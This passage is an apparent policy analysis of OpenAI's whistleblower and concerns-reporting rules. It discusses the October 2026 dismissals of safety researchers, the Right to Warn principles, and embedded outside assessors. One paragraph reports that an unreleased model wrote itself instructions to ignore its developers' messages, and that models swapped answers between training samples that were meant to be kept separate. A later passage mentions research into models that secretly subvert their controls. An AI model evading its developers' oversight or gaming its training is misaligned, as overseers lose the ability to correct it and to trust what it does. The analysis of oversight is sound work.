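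Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. They accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not its own behavior. Koch also leads AIWI, so this criticism isn't fully independent of AIWI's assessment of the policy. The timing makes OpenAI look inconsistent, but a company can promise auditors access through official channels and still object to private chats with an outside researcher.

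#### Applying the policy

A dismissal is plainly an adverse action. Whether the three had done something the policy protects is less certain.

Their best argument is probably that, according to the Journal, they campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. OpenAI asks staff to raise AI Safety Concerns in ordinary discussion first, so this campaign could count as raising a concern even if nobody contacted Compliance. It's unclear whether any of them also filed a formal report.

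Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are a weaker basis for claiming protection, because the policy protects outside reports only when they go to government bodies. Korbak may have been authorized to talk to METR as part of his job, but doing authorized work isn't the same as raising a concern. He and Balesni could also argue that they took part in an investigation, since they worked on the Hugging Face case. The policy doesn't define "investigation", though the term seems to mean inquiries into reported concerns.

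State law offers little protection for the outside conversations either. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock explained that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

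The hardest question is whether OpenAI fired the researchers because of their advocacy. The reason it gave, mishandling sensitive information, is Misconduct under the policy. OpenAI's examples of Misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties, improper system access and the unauthorized use of alternative communication channels. These closely match the allegations about Greenblatt, the executive's inbox and Signal. Raising a concern doesn't excuse a person from these rules. The dismissals were probably retaliation under OpenAI's definition if it would have forgiven a less outspoken researcher for the same conduct, but not if it would have fired anyone who did the same things.

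The researchers can cite the lack of written reasons and what OpenAI allegedly told Korbak and Balesni, who both described complaints about contact with safety groups. OpenAI can cite an investigation that began with a suspected leak, and the claim of repeated violations. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the company reportedly found that the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. They may have had something to hide, or they may have used the setting for ordinary privacy, as many people do. The setting may also have deleted the messages that could have settled the dispute.

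An action can count as retaliation if its purpose was to discourage people from speaking. The fear that the researchers describe among their former colleagues doesn't prove that purpose, because a dismissal for a genuine leak might also frighten the whole safety team.

If one of the three sued under the TFAIA, the legal test could favor them. They would first need to show that they had made a disclosure the Act protects, and their general advocacy for monitoring might not qualify. If they also showed that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence that it would have fired them anyway. So far OpenAI hasn't published its findings, the rules it says each person broke or the information it says they shared. The public also doesn't know how it has treated other employees who broke the same rules.

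Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman in a letter dated October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by November 13.

Citing The New York Times, the letter also said that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin doesn't identify the two employees or report what happened to them afterward.

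## Reporting outside the company, and the Right to Warn principles

### The external reporting clause

In the 2026 version, OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority. They don't have to notify the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith.

The clause names the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (which handles workplace discrimination), the National Labor Relations Board (which handles disputes over workers' right to organize), and Congress. It also covers any other government body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. Staff can use the California Attorney General's hotline to report possible violations of law, including the TFAIA, and "potentially catastrophic safety issues."

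In the 2024 version, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not prohibit" people from going to the same three agencies or to any other agency that enforces laws. Congress doesn't enforce laws, so someone who spoke to a Senate committee could not rely on that sentence. The sentence also included no promise about retaliation. The general ban on retaliation might have covered outside reports, but readers had to infer that. The new sentence about notice also addresses the 2024 complaint to the SEC about prior consent.

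The older wording was better in two ways. It applied to "anyone", which would include a former employee, whereas the 2026 clause addresses "you", meaning OpenAI Personnel. It also expressly allowed people to give an agency documents and take part in its hearings, while the 2026 clause mentions only reporting concerns. Whistleblower law may still protect an employee who gives an agency test results, but the policy no longer expressly allows it.

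The clause covers both Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns, so staff can go to an authority about a dangerous model even if nobody has broken a rule. It's less clear which technical bodies count as authorities. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, but it isn't a regulator. An employee who wrote to it might have to show that some law authorizes it to receive reports.

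### What employees must keep secret

OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets because, it says, its technology has implications for US national security. Its announcement of the revised policy says that other companies in the industry make the same distinction. OpenAI makes an exception for protected disclosures, such as telling the SEC about securities fraud.

This exception covers only disclosures that the law protects. Suppose an employee wants to warn a Senate staffer about a training method that is legal but, in her view, dangerous. The external reporting clause lets her raise the concern, but her confidentiality agreement may still forbid her to explain how the method works, because there may be no statute protecting that explanation. OpenAI doesn't tell staff how much they can reveal in a case like this.

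The announcement mentions only trade secrets, but the policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as Misconduct, under the heading of confidential information. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, distinguishes the two categories in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a system works that another organization could use to copy it. He defines confidential information as anything the company hasn't made public, including internal discussions and safety work that gives it no competitive advantage. He imagines a company whose staff openly say among themselves that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Repeating that outside the company would reveal nothing useful to a competitor, but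 under OpenAI's policy it could still be a leak.

### Public disclosure in the European Union

OpenAI's terms for the European Union are the only part of the policy that allows for going to the media. They say that EU law may protect a public disclosure, for example to journalists or civil society organizations, if the person:

- has already reported the concern internally or to a competent authority, which took no appropriate action within the legal time limit;
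- reasonably believes that the concern presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or
- reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

Any one of these is enough. The EU terms protect reports about potential breaches of EU law, even when it's unclear how the law applies, so they may not protect someone whose concern involves no possible breach. Staff in the United States have no equivalent terms.

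### The Right to Warn letter

The four principles come from the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wrote that until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But they said confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws don't cover risks that nobody regulates yet.

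Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, and Saunders explains what kind of information each one concerns:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits that people have earned. This principle concerns public information and personal opinions.
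2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Employees could share any confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets.
3. The company will support open criticism and let current and former employees take concerns to the same three recipients or to the public. They could share confidential information related to the concern, but not trade secrets or other intellectual property.
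4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This covers all confidential information related to the concern, though people should avoid releasing more than necessary.

The signatories concede in the last principle that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going public. Until then, the signatories say, employees should remain free to go to the public.

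### How the policy compares

OpenAI's policy does not meet the first principle because it has no clause on non-disparagement agreements or vested equity. OpenAI has addressed much of this separately by withdrawing its non-disparagement terms in 2024 and promising not to cancel vested equity. Saunders and the senators who wrote to Altman also wanted to know whether OpenAI might bar its critics from selling their shares, and the policy doesn't settle that. The policy's ban on "any adverse action" might protect a current employee who loses a chance to sell shares after reporting a concern, but probably not a former employee who criticizes the company in an interview.

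The policy partly meets the second principle. The Integrity Line is anonymous, but the policy mentions no outside audit, so employees have to trust OpenAI on this. "Verifiably" anonymous presumably means more than that. Reports reach the board only if the people handling them pass them on. The policy refers people who want to contact regulators to the government's own channels. It offers no route to an independent organization and, outside the EU terms, doesn't cover former employees.

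In Saunders's example of a good system, an anonymous report goes at the same time to every board member, a relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep embarrassing concerns quiet. OpenAI's system protects anonymity better than that phone line, but its reports still go to a single team inside the company, a weakness that sending them to several recipients would fix.

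The policy also partly meets the third principle. OpenAI says it will "expect, value, and protect" good-faith debate, but it means debate inside the company. The external reporting clause allows staff to go to regulators. The policy doesn't give them permission to raise concerns with the public or an independent organization, and the rule against unauthorized disclosure covers much of what they might want to say. Criticism based entirely on public facts isn't a leak, but the policy doesn't clearly protect it. One of Saunders's examples of bad conduct is a company firing an employee for a research paper that criticizes the AI industry using only public information. An OpenAI employee in that position could argue that she had raised a concern in good faith, but OpenAI could answer that she hadn't used any of the channels in the policy.

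Outside the EU, the policy does not meet the fourth principle. It treats media leaks as Misconduct and makes no exception for employees who have tried every other route. By the signatories' reasoning, employees should remain free to go public until the second principle is fully met, but OpenAI clearly doesn't accept this. However, the first of the EU conditions is close to what the signatories wanted, and OpenAI already has to work with it in Europe, so it is harder to argue that such a last resort is unworkable.

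### The case for OpenAI's limits

An AI company has good reasons to limit what staff can disclose. A description of a training method could help a competitor or a hostile government, and nobody can take it back after publication. OpenAI says that evaluating an AI Safety Concern "can be a high context endeavor". An outsider who sees one alarming test result may not know that the team has already fixed the problem. If any disagreement could end up in a newspaper, researchers might be more guarded in what they write to each other, making problems harder to catch early.

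The signatories accept part of this. Saunders gives examples of employees who misuse the principles. One submits trade secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping they will leak, and another posts a rant containing intellectual property without trying the anonymous process. He mainly objects to relying on the company's judgment. "In general, trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation," he writes, because its leaders have an incentive to play down problems and to define confidentiality broadly enough to keep everything quiet.

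He proposes an independent organization that has to protect what it learns but has no incentive to hide problems. It could say publicly that it had received several worrying reports about a company without giving the details, which would address much of the worry about secrecy. Its specialists could also ask for any context they lacked. OpenAI already lets staff take concerns to Congress, whose members usually know less about testing AI models than a specialist evaluator does, so the need for context can't be the whole reason for excluding evaluators.

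The national security argument is strongest for model weights and technical designs, and much weaker for the fact that a team skipped a test or ignored a warning. OpenAI could let staff share such facts with an approved outside body and still keep its trade secrets.

### An example: inadequate tests

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco believes that OpenAI's safety tests for a new model are not hard enough to reveal a serious danger. The company has followed the law and its own Preparedness Framework. She has good reasons for her view, so she meets the policy's definition of good faith.

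| Who she tells | Does the policy protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary work channels |
| The Integrity Line | Yes | Staff can escalate a safety concern there at any time |
| A regulator | Yes | It is an outside authority |
| Congress | Yes | The policy names it as an outside authority |
| METR, an outside evaluator | No | It is not a government body |
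| A journalist | No | The policy lists media leaks as Misconduct |

If she reports to a regulator, her protection is weaker than the table suggests, because she isn't reporting an illegal act and may have only the TFAIA to rely on if OpenAI breaks its promise. State laws differ, and according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, New York protects people who disclose a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, so she might be better protected if she worked in an office there.

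If OpenAI had assigned her to work with METR, as it had assigned Korbak before the October 2026 dismissals, discussing the tests with METR might not count as a leak. Even then, the policy wouldn't treat the conversation as a protected report.

The employee could use published information to argue to a journalist that the whole industry tests its models badly without leaking confidential information, but handing over the test results would be a leak. A colleague in Europe could invoke the EU terms only if the weak tests might also breach EU law.

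She can get an outside opinion with less risk through Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. AIWI also recommends that anyone with a high-stakes concern speak to an independent lawyer before reporting it, even internally.

### Publishing reports of model misbehavior

Since the policy came out, OpenAI has introduced two measures that could get more safety information to the public. The first, published on September 16, 2026, is a framework for reporting model misalignment. Any employee can flag a case of suspected model misbehavior for the safety and alignment teams to review. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), each case then goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days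 and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually complex cases involving other organizations, take longer. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication of the details.

OpenAI says the framework favors transparency even when the company isn't sure how significant an incident is. The first six reports described some embarrassing incidents. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own context summaries, including some to ignore messages from its developers. In another, models used an internal software repository to swap answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate.

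This gives staff a regular way to ask for a safety problem to be made public, which the Raising Concerns Policy does not provide, but the company makes the decision. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, and is overruled, can escalate to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin mention no further appeal to the board or to anyone outside the company. The framework moves OpenAI a little closer to the third principle without giving employees any right to speak publicly themselves.

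It also covers only the behavior of models, so the researcher in the example couldn't use it to complain about weak tests unless a model had misbehaved.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The second measure is a pilot program that embeds outside researchers in the company. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will study, for example, whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch it.

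The Right to Warn signatories had expert organizations like Apollo in mind, but OpenAI employees can't talk freely to Apollo's assessors. The assessors can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee who doesn't want OpenAI to know about her concern would have little reason to contact them.

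Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A rule like this stops assessors from publishing rumors. But if an employee saw something that left no record Apollo can check, the public may learn of it only if OpenAI confirms it.

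Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

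The assessors do have some advantages over an employee who uses the Integrity Line. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and that the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI and controls what its report says. But OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

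Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether evaluations can get a model to subvert the controls on it. If the researcher in the example were on Apollo's approved list, she could tell the team why she thinks the tests are too easy, and they could check by running harder ones. If they found the danger, Apollo could report it, subject to OpenAI's redactions, without relying on her word. If she weren't on the list, OpenAI would have to know about the conversation before she could explain the problem.
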